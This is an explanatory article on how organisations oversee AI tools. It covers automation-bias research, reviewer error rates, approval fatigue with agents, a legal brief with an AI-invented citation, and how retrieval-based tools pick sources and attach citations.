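# Human oversight of AI tools in organisations: checking sources and auditing staff use

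## What does it mean for people to oversee an AI tool at work?

Human oversight of an AI tool means people monitor the tool, judge its outputs and have the power to change or stop any resulting action. In an office, the tool is typically a program that drafts letters, summarises files, answers questions about policy, ranks job applicants or scores loan applications. The oversight is usually a promise that a member of staff will check the results.

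In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's running record of AI in the workplace. About half (49%) said their organisation had integrated AI tools, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, and that most of them notice no change in mental effort. Searching and writing are also the tasks in which an outdated source or a wrong figure can slip into a document that looks finished.

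The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, opens its briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) with a definition of human oversight that includes monitoring, judging and intervening. Each of these can fail separately. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight is deliberate. An organisation has to assign somebody to it and train that person, so a colleague who happens to notice an odd paragraph is not overseeing the tool. The overseer may also be the user. A caseworker who drafts with a tool and corrects its mistakes holds both roles, and this is probably the usual case in ordinary office work.

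### In, on and over the loop

Most writing on human oversight sorts it by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or amend each output before it takes effect. For example, a benefits officer might read a drafted decision letter, correct the dates and sign it before it goes out. In *Key terms*, the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency similarly defines the person's role as reviewing inputs and outputs and making the final decision. With a human on the loop, the tool proceeds by itself while a person watches and steps in when needed. For example, a tool might forward incoming email to departments while a supervisor follows the queue and pulls back messages sent to the wrong one.

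Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a more distant position, "over the loop", in which a person sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. A head of customer service is over the loop if she decides which kinds of complaint the tool may answer, then reads the monthly totals of corrections and repeat complaints but none of the replies. A related term, "human in command", comes from 2019 EU guidance and means the person who keeps ultimate authority over the system (*AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). More distant oversight takes fewer hours, but more mistakes reach the public before anyone sees them.

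Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the vocabulary of human oversight "vexingly ambiguous" and classify the arrangements by the person's causal role instead. A person in the loop has a constitutive role, because the process produces no output without their contribution. A person on the loop has a corrective role, because the process would finish without them but they can prevent, modify or override the result. On this account, only the corrective role is oversight in the full sense. An officer who must sign every letter therefore provides no oversight if she signs as a matter of routine, a consequence that *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) spells out.

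Offices will no doubt keep saying "in the loop", and the officer with the letter can play both roles, since she may amend it as well as sign it. But Baum and Laux's distinction matters for evidence, because a count of approvals proves that an approval step exists without proving that anyone has ever used it to stop a letter.

### Meaningful and effective oversight

The EDPS uses the terms "meaningful" and "effective" to distinguish real oversight from routine sign-off. Oversight is "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a procedural formality, which requires the organisation to put that person in a position to monitor the system in substance. It is "effective" when the involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, or making decisions better and more reliable. Both definitions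 mention better decisions, but the first emphasises the reviewer's position and powers, while the second emphasises the effects on the people subject to those decisions.

A formal oversight role can fall short in practice, as it did in Poland's public employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm there sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Client advisers formally supervised every decision and could override the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

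Drawing on Sterz and colleagues (2024), the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight. The system must offer a way to intervene, and the overseer must have the information to evaluate its decisions, the agency to depart from them, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers had an override option on their screens but lacked most of the other three conditions.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals of effective oversight, which differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is handover, in which a person takes the work back when the tool fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the person must spot a bad output that the tool presents as a good one. The hardest is synergy, in which people and the tool together outperform either alone. This requires the reviewer to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone. An organisation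 that promises "human review" seldom says which of these goals it means, and a reviewer who can manage a handover may be poor at detecting errors.

### What organisations actually set up

*Beyond the Principle* (Ozturk and Hartzel, 2026), a paper for the information-systems conference AMCIS, examines how organisations put the promise of human oversight into practice. It qualitatively analyses generative AI projects in eight organisations, some in regulated settings, and finds three recurring patterns.

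In "AI recommendation", the tool proposes an output and the end user verifies it. For example, an AI policy assistant answers an adviser's question, and the adviser checks the answer. In "AI-supported work", staff do the core of the job and the tool contributes at structured checkpoints, as when an analyst writes a report and has the tool draft one section or test one table. In "AI-led workflows", the tool carries out a sequence of steps, while staff supervise at set points and handle exceptions. An example would be an invoice system that reads, matches and queues payments, and stops for a clerk when the amounts differ.

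Ozturk and Hartzel link the choice among these arrangements to six characteristics of the task, and conclude that a uniform rule for all uses fails. Fortune (2026) reached a similar conclusion, because staff already work with AI in such different ways that simply ordering them to provide human oversight will produce "wildly inconsistent results". Ozturk and Hartzel's framework covers only eight organisations, and it records which arrangement each one considered workable, not how many errors got through. Still, a given arrangement can suit some tasks badly. For example, a clerk who approves the final payment in a ten-step workflow cannot tell from the total which step went wrong.

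### The charge of humanwashing

If arrangements differ this much, the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't convey much, and some researchers think it is harmful. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase to greenwashing, language that presents a product in the best possible light and leaves out the uncomfortable facts.

Their argument starts with the history of the phrase "human in the loop". In early work on remotely operated machines, the loop was a real circuit. Sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the motors, and engineers could extend the circuit to include a human operator. A system that scores loan applications has no such circuit. It takes in information from many places and sends out a decision, usually to somebody who supplied only part of that information. In everyday use, to be "kept in the loop" means to be informed,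 normally without having to do anything. The phrase can therefore reassure people that a human has control when that person may only be kept informed. There are also incentives to leave it vague, because some legal protections apply only to decisions that no human took part in.

Wilson and colleagues would replace the metaphor with plain questions about who takes part, where they sit in the process, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether their intervention has any meaningful effect. They conclude that the phrase is probably humanwashing when the person has no evident effect on decisions.

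Gaube and colleagues offer a template for answering those questions in writing. It records the task, each person's authority and responsibilities, how often they monitor, the rules by which they decide, and how they document their reasons. They tried it on four cases. In one, about hiring, filling in the template exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires a statement of what staff must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. For low-risk internal uses, it lists the items to look at: names, dates, amounts and thresholds, policy references or citations, and any conclusions.

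A stated task, a stated authority and a record answer the complaint that oversight is vague, but only partly answer the question of whether it works. Gaube and colleagues tested whether their template helps people think through an oversight arrangement, but did not test whether it led to fewer errors. Oregon makes the review log optional and, for many uses, accepts signing off a document or closing a ticket as sufficient control. A closed ticket shows only that somebody clicked, so an organisation that wants to know whether anyone read the material has to check more closely and examine more than one kind of evidence.

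### Sources, outputs and patterns of use

Suppose a tenants' advice service gives its staff a retrieval-based tool, which is an AI tool that searches a set of documents or the web and then writes an answer from what it found. The documents and databases it is allowed to search are its source library.

An adviser asks an AI tool whether a tenant can challenge a rent increase, and the tool drafts a letter that cites official guidance. Overseeing the tool includes checking that the guidance exists, is still in force and supports the claim it is cited for. It also includes checking the letter itself, which may be wrong for this tenant even if the guidance is sound, because the tool misread the date of the notice or left out an exception. Oversight also covers how the service's twenty advisers use the tool over six months. A review might find that half of them never open a cited document, or that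 they use the tool for eviction cases that the service's policy reserves for a solicitor.

People overseeing an AI tool need to verify its sources and outputs. The reviewer has to compare a particular claim with something outside the tool, such as the guidance or the tenant's file, and can usually establish whether it is correct before the letter goes out. Fortune described workers who instead asked the AI to check its own work and then accepted its confident justification of a wrong answer.

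A single letter can't show the pattern of how staff use an AI tool, so examining that pattern requires a use audit. In a use audit, someone other than the user periodically examines how staff use the tool against written criteria and documents the examination. The auditor may well verify a sample of letters, but the findings concern the overall pattern of use.

The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Any one of those agreements could be sensible, and only the total raises the suspicion of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even the total proves nothing until someone compares it with the tool's accuracy. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, officers who follow it 95 times may be judging every case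 correctly. If it is right only 80 times, they have accepted at least 15 wrong recommendations, even if all five they rejected were wrong.

Neither kind of check can replace the other. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which can halt or correct a single output, from systemic oversight, which uses data from days or weeks and can reveal problems such as unequal treatment of groups. An audit looks back, and as the EDPS warns about reviewing samples, the harm may already have happened by the time anyone finds it. Verification is timely but narrow, since an adviser who carefully checks her own letters won't learn from doing so that her colleagues don't check theirs.

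### Fairness to the public and fairness to staff

An audit of "fair use" can mean two things. One is fairness to the people the decisions affect, which means that applicants, borrowers or claimants in similar circumstances get similar results, whatever group they belong to. The other is fairness to the staff being audited, which means judging them all by the same criteria, which they knew beforehand, and holding them responsible only for what they had the time and authority to prevent.

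Staff need that protection because a human reviewer is convenient to blame. *AI and Human Oversight* relays a warning from medicine about the "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and even patients take the blame for failures that began in an opaque AI system. The EDPS likewise says that overseers should not become scapegoats, and that an error should lead to an inquiry into the tools, procedures and workload behind it. Oregon's guidance asks reviewers to be able to say, before release, "If this is wrong, it's on me". This is reasonable to ask of someone who had the sources and an hour to read them, but much less reasonable for someone with forty letters to clear in a morning. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, expects reviewers to have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence. An employer that has not provided these is poorly placed to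 hold a reviewer responsible for errors in the way Oregon's guidance asks.

Unfair conditions for staff can also lead to unfair decisions about the public. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for validating automated debt notices. Management set targets that put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees let notices go out to welfare recipients without proper review.

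## When does a human reviewer catch an AI tool's mistakes?

Experiments show that even well-trained reviewers miss many of an AI tool's mistakes, though reviewers with more time than the Robodebt staff and no volume targets would surely catch more than they did. Most of the controlled evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant a wrong diagnosis and compare the doctor's answer with the right one. The exact figures won't apply to an office that drafts letters, but reviewers there probably have the same habits.

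### Too much trust and too little

A caseworker shows automation bias when she accepts the tool's date for a notice even though the notice, open on her other screen, shows a different one. The opposite mistake is unwarranted distrust, in which a reviewer rejects or rewrites correct output. Needless rewriting takes time and can introduce errors.

Reviewers can come to reject fewer of a tool's findings as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked over 100,000 scans that nearly 400 radiologists read while a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Meanwhile, the number of scans each radiologist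 read per month nearly doubled. Agreement rates alone can't show whether the radiologists had learned when the tool was right or were busier and had stopped questioning it.

Reviewers are more likely to accept a tool's output when they are under time pressure. The EDPS cites a 2017 study by Cummings, which describes how people in aviation stop looking for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, especially when time is short. A heavy workload has the same effect, since a reviewer with forty letters to check in a morning has only a few minutes for each. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users also defer more to a tool when its output is harder to verify independently, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

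Less obviously, reviewers can also miss mistakes because they are rare. If a tool makes a mistake in one letter out of a hundred, a caseworker who reviews fifty letters a day will see one about every two days, and close reading will feel more pointless with each uneventful hour. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a tool and how much reliance it deserves. Serious failures may be too rare to correct that gap. A rare but memorable error can also create distrust, because a reviewer who never learned what caused it may start rejecting anything similar.

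The effects of lost practice take longer to show. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more of the work a system does, the less practised the person who has to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to current AI systems. A caseworker who hasn't calculated a benefit by hand for two years will struggle to spot a wrong calculation, and may reject a correct one because it looks unfamiliar.

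### What reviewers do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast scans. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

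More experienced radiologists did better when the AI tool's suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group rated only 45.5% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 24.8% correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 81.3% when it was right, and inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% and 79.7% correctly.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these numbers directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. It was wrong in 30% of cases, and few hospitals would keep a real tool with that error rate. The comparison is also between correct and incorrect advice, so part of the gap comes from the benefit of correct advice.

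In a later mammography experiment, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked a cancer case as clear, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. It seems some of them didn't weigh the image against the AI's opinion at all, because they had hardly looked at the cancer.

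Language models present wrong advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reported that about 70% of the participants consulted the model and that the physicians exposed to flawed advice did significantly worse. This result is worrying for organisations that rely on a training course to keep their reviewers alert.

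AI advice may influence doctors less in a working clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, test ordering and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This counts against the fear that doctors copy what a chatbot gives them, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a false statement in the chatbot's material.

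### Where overriding worked

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* reports a more encouraging result. Radiologists reading over 32,000 scans overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time, and nearly nine in ten of their overrides were correct. The underlying study examined an algorithm from the company Aidoc, which flagged suspected pulmonary embolisms on CT scans to help radiologists decide which to read first. The trade publication Respiratory Therapy reports that the algorithm and the radiologists agreed on 98.18% of negative scans and 93.75% of positive ones. Expert chest radiologists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of cases and with the AI in 11.3%.

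The radiologists and the AI disagreed on about 640 of the 32,000 scans (2%). The radiologists were right in about 570 of these cases and the AI in about 70. Those 570 corrections benefit patients. But the experts ruled only on disagreements, so a clot that both the AI and the radiologist missed would count as agreement, and automation bias produces that kind of error. The study is therefore good evidence that overrides were usually right, but it can't show how many wrong outputs the radiologists accepted.

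"Overrode" is also slightly misleading, because these radiologists were examining each scan to make a diagnosis, as they would have done without the tool, and had everything they needed to disagree with it. An office reviewer who sees only a finished letter is much less able to tell when the tool is wrong.

*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* compares every result with a reference standard, which avoids the problem of shared errors. The AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and radiologists working with the AI made 7. Most of the AI's errors were false alarms (36 of 43), while most of the radiologists' were missed clots (17 of 29). People and tools that make different mistakes can correct each other, but a caseworker and a drafting tool can't do so if both rely on the same outdated guidance.

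### Errors caught and errors added

A reviewer removes some errors and adds others, so whether review helps depends on how many of each there are. Let *e* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is then:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

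The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduces. The table shows the formula applied to 1,000 outputs, using invented numbers.

| Tool's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*d*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*f*) | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
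| 1% | 60% | 2% | 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 1% | 30% | 2% | 10 | 7 | 20 | 27 |
| 1% | 60% | 0.2% | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

With a 5% error rate, review removes 30 errors and adds 19, a modest gain. With a 1% error rate, the same reviewer removes 6 and adds about 20, which more than doubles the number of errors. Rearranging the formula shows that review reduces errors only when *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 3.2% for this reviewer. If a supplier's upgrade lowers the error rate below that level, she will add more errors than she removes, even if she works exactly as before. She would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, as in the third row, because reviewers become less attentive when errors are rare.

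The last row shows that the damage comes mostly from unnecessary changes. In the Aidoc study, reviewers wrongly overrode the tool on about 70 of some 32,000 scans, so *f* was roughly 0.2%. A reviewer who makes so few wrong changes can improve even a very accurate tool.

The mammography figures are much worse. The inexperienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study had a *d* of 19.8% and an *f* of 20.3%. With a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, that gives a final error rate of about 38%, compared with 30% if they had accepted every suggestion. The very experienced readers' error rate would be about 29%, barely better than the supposed AI alone. The *f* values are unusually high because any departure from the correct category counts as an error here, but the calculation still shows that a reviewer's seniority does little to guarantee a lower error rate.

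The formula counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. An adviser who corrects one wrong eviction deadline but introduces harmless errors into three correct sentences has raised the error count and still helped the tenant. Before dropping a review step, an organisation would need to weight errors by the harm they do and estimate *d* and *f* for its own staff, for instance by placing known mistakes (seeded errors) among real items.

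### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose work the EDPS drew on for its own list of conditions, argue that a person is an effective overseer if and only if they meet four requirements. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise these in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*: the overseer must have the means to intervene (causal power), know enough to recognise a risk and reduce it (epistemic access), be in control of their own actions, as someone exhausted or drunk is not (self-control), and be motivated to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The claim is strong because it implies that a reviewer with excellent knowledge and full authority is still ineffective if she is too tired to read.

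The EDPS sets out twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight, and most of them amount to taking one of these requirements for granted.

To have causal power, overseers need the authority to decide and a workable way to override the system. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Polish job-centre advisers had an override, but many could not realistically use it.

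Four more assumptions concern what the overseer knows. Organisations assume that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. In an office, a drafting tool can answer a question about an unusual tenancy in wording as confident as its answer to a routine one. Organisations also assume that overseers know what to do and that explanations will help them do it. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers who used a risk score for partner violence reportedly often lacked the training to interpret it, and sometimes followed it uncritically.

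Overseers may be unable to do the task because human attention is limited. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She had the means to intervene, but people are bad at watching a machine when they almost never have to act. Investigators found that Uber's system did too little to guard against that distraction. Overseers may also lack the right intentions, as happened under Robodebt.

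The remaining four points concern how the person and the tool work together. Automation can change human judgement, and a decision can still be automated when a person supervises it. Police in Durham, England, had the final say over a tool that predicted reoffending, but they often followed its recommendation. A person and a machine together don't necessarily work better than either alone. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX distrusted a system that sometimes pushed the nose down, but they lacked the information and training to override it in an emergency. Oversight also can't make up for a bad tool. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many had neither the time nor the understanding to challenge it.

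### Do changes to the interface help?

One popular remedy is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. This should help, because people are more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. The EDPS recommends it for work that isn't urgent, and it also leaves a record of who changed their mind after seeing the tool's output. But the EDPS gives no figure for how many errors it prevents. The reviewer also has to do the task herself first, which is practical for a yes-or-no decision on a claim but defeats the purpose of a tool that drafts ten-page reports.

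The evidence is mixed on whether an AI tool's explanations help reviewers catch its mistakes. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A newer randomised experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists assess 20 real cases each. The results depended heavily on how the model presented its answer, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect advice. Step-by-step reasoning may help because it gives the reader particular steps to check against the scan. By the same logic, a caseworker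 would get more from "the notice is dated 3 May, so the deadline is 17 May" than from a paragraph on why deadlines matter.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gives some support for showing reviewers confidence scores. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a confidence score for the advice. The score was the average of ratings from three language models from different families, shown as a number and a traffic light. Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points), so the effect could be small or substantial. Because they got both signals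 together, the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. A green light could also mislead physicians if all three models rated a wrong answer highly.

A last option is to give reviewers fewer but harder cases. In four small workshops, Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer where the AI was likely to award points wrongly. Interviews and discussions like these show what reviewers find workable, but not whether it helps them catch more errors.

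Reviewing only some outputs can leave fewer errors than reviewing all or none of them, provided that something can pick out the right cases. Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a rule selects 100 outputs that contain 6 of those errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors but introduces errors into 2% of correct outputs will leave about 8 errors in total, compared with 24 if she reviews everything and 10 if she reviews nothing. She also has ten times as long for each case as she would if she reviewed everything. But nobody checks the other 900 outputs, so their 4 errors go through. If those errors fall mostly on one group of clients, the rule has created an unfairness that the reviewer will never see.

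### Why approving each step fails with agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a database, changing a record and sending an email, with little human direction. Many agents ask the user to approve actions along the way. These requests tend to wear users out, even though they look like the strictest form of human in the loop. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving.

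Suppose, for illustration, that a task takes 40 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of an error. About 33% of tasks will contain at least one error. If a reviewer checks every step and catches 60% of the errors, about 15% of tasks will still contain one she missed. At fifteen seconds per check, reviewing twenty tasks would take her more than three hours, and she would need to stay equally alert through all 800 checks.

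Fifteen seconds is also too little time for each decision, which requires the reviewer to remember the goal, follow the plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee what the next action will cause. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced software developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. A step that is harmless in itself can also be wrong in context. For example, a clerk who approves "update the payment record" may have no way to see that, six steps earlier, the agent took the amount from last year's rates.

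The paper argues from earlier research and doesn't measure how often people approve harmful steps, but its case against asking them to approve every step is persuasive. Kasneci and Kasneci propose sorting actions by risk. Low-risk actions go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones need confirmation from a person who can see the evidence, and high-risk ones need independent verification. For the clerk, that might mean the agent reads files without prompting, then stops once for confirmation before any money moves, showing the amount, the rate and its source on the same screen. Mitchell and colleagues would also rotate reviewers and have them regularly practise the underlying work, so that they can still recognise a wrong amount.

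### The Boies Schiller brief

A human reviewer can miss an AI tool's mistake even in a task as well defined as checking the citations in a legal brief. In March 2026, lawyers for shoppers suing Amazon over the labelling of dietary supplements explained to a Seattle judge how an invented citation had got into their brief. Riley (2026) reports in *Anatomy Of A Citation Hallucination* that the lawyers had used a generative AI tool to "harmonize" drafts, and that the tool introduced the error. A fifth-year associate at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner was assigned to check the citations but missed it.

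In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Response to Defendant Amazon.com Services, LLC's Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers explain how they cited a nonexistent subsection of a federal statute. A lawyer at Just Food Law, one of the firms on the case, used AI on a draft around 12 January. Lawyers from that firm and another kept editing the text and filed it on 21 January. The person responsible for checking citations checked the case law properly but didn't verify the quotations from the statute or the citations to it. Another lawyer read a draft thoroughly, but nobody told him that colleagues had used AI or asked him to check legal citations.

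Boies Schiller had the usual formal safeguards. Its policy had required lawyers to verify AI-generated content independently since 2024, and the firm had reminded staff several times in the autumn of 2025, after AI had put false citations into another of its briefs. The associate also had causal power, and could have looked up the statute in minutes. In its reply to the court, Amazon (2026) pointed out that the real provision is short and had been central to the lawsuit for three years, and that the brief repeatedly relied on the invented subsection.

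The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews an important decision. More than two people had read this brief, but people reading the same draft don't necessarily check it independently, particularly when each can assume that somebody else is looking up the law. "Harmonising" also sounds like a change of style, so a reader has little reason to suspect that the legal content has changed. A citation check is only safe if it comes after the last AI edit and covers every kind of authority. A corrected brief needs the same check. The one the lawyers sent the court still cited the non-existent subsection twice.

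## Where does a retrieval-based tool get its answers, and what can go wrong with the sources?

The invented subsection in the Amazon brief came from a tool that was editing text. A retrieval-based tool should be safer, because it searches a source library before it answers and cites what it found. *A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering*, an article from the research organisation TAIRC, cites a test with questions that need facts from several documents. Accuracy rose from 40% without a search to 66% with one that ran in several steps. About a third of the answers were still wrong, though the questions were harder than most that an office would ask.

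Suppose a manager asks her company's tool how much unused annual leave someone can carry over after parental leave. The current policy, dated January 2026, limits carry-over to five days, but the next paragraph lifts that limit for staff returning from parental leave, so the right answer is "all of it". The previous policy, from 2023, allowed ten days and made no exception.

### From the library to the answer

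The tool can only search documents that someone has added to its library. If the 2026 policy is missing, the tool will find the 2023 one and answer "ten days", with an accurate citation to a genuine company document. If the library holds both, either may come up, because a search for similar wording doesn't rank newer text higher unless someone builds that in.

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a question-answering tool like those in commercial use and sorted its errors into 16 types, according to the step that caused them. They left out faults in the documents the tool searches. TAIRC's article argues that public-interest services must account for these faults, because a benefits assistant that searches an outdated manual perfectly still gives wrong answers. An outdated source is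 also hard to spot from the answer, because the source looks sound apart from its date.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often only a paragraph or two long, and indexes them. Many tools index a passage by its embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

A split in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. In the leave policy, the second paragraph might begin "This limit does not apply to staff returning from parental leave" and never mention annual leave or carrying it over, so on its own it would look like a weak match for the manager's question. Leung and colleagues found the same fault when they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The search missed the passage with the explanation because that passage referred only to "the country".

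Longer passages, or a small overlap between neighbouring ones, keep more of the context. But long passages also mix topics. One such passage led the tool to answer a question about a cleaning company's financial controls with unrelated text about business risks. Splitting a staff handbook at its headings is probably the best start, since whoever wrote it has usually put each rule next to its exceptions.

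When the manager asks her question, the tool computes an embedding for it as well and looks for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between the question's list of numbers, *q*, and the passage's list, *p*:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. Dividing by the lists' magnitudes keeps the score between −1 and 1. A score near 1 means the passage closely resembles the question, but the passage may still not answer it. The 2023 policy, for example, resembles the manager's question about as closely as the 2026 policy does.

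Two-part questions are particularly risky because the closest passages may all concern one part. When Leung and colleagues asked about financing at two companies, every top passage was about the same company. The tool may also miss relevant passages that use different words from the question, such as when staff ask about "holiday" and the policy says "annual leave". Tools can compensate by rephrasing the question in several ways, or by combining the similarity search with a keyword search.

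A tool may fetch thirty passages this way, but it usually gives only a few to the model that writes the answer. A ranking model chooses them by comparing each passage with the question and putting the passages in order. It can place a near match above the passage that contains the answer. A paragraph about carrying over leave after long-term sickness, for example, shares almost every word with the manager's question. If that paragraph and its neighbours fill the five places available, the exception for parental leave ranks sixth and is left out. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question was which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence. The search found both prison terms, but the passage with the eight-year sentence fell below the cut-off, so the tool named the defendant who got four years.

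The model then writes an answer from the passages it received, and can also draw on what it learned in training. If no passage answers the question, it may supply a rule that is common in other employers' handbooks. It may also treat a gap in the documents as a "no". When Leung and colleagues asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the tool answered that it had raised nothing, although the documents simply didn't mention fundraising that month. The equivalent here is "there is no exception for parental leave", which a manager would find quite believable. The model can also misread the right passages. When asked which of two companies had changed its board earlier, the same tool treated December as earlier than October.

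### Citation support and citation faithfulness

The tool also attaches citations, and each can fail in two ways. A citation lacks support if the cited passage neither states nor implies the claim attached to it. A citation is unfaithful if the tool didn't use the passage to form its answer but attached it afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call support "correctness" in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful if the tool retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the claim causally depends on the document.

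A citation can therefore be unfaithful even when the source supports the answer, because the model may not have used that source to produce it. Suppose another manager asks about the limit for an ordinary employee. The model writes "five days" because many employers have that limit, then finds the 2026 policy and cites it. The manager opens the policy, sees five days, and gives the employee the right answer. If the company later raises the limit to eight days, a tool that had relied on the policy would change its answer, but this one may go on writing "five days" and cite the new policy for it.

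Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite a document that merely contained the right words. They used Command-R+, which Cohere had trained specifically to answer with citations, and 1,444 real questions that Wikipedia can answer. For each question, the model received the five best passages and wrote an answer. The researchers then added a short phrase from the answer to a passage unrelated to the claim and asked again. For example, the model had correctly named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films. After the researchers put "Carl Weathers" at the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that text as well.

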